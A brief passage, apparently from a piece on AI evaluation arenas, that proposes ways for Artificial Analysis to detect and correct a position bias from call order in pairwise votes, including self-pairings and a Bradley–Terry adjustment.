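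If the order of the calls is random, publishing the share of votes won by the second call would show how large the effect is. Artificial Analysis could also pair some agents with themselves, without adding any delay. Any clear departure from 50% in those rounds would have to come from the order of the calls. The Bradley–Terry model could then correct for it, as Voice Showdown's does.
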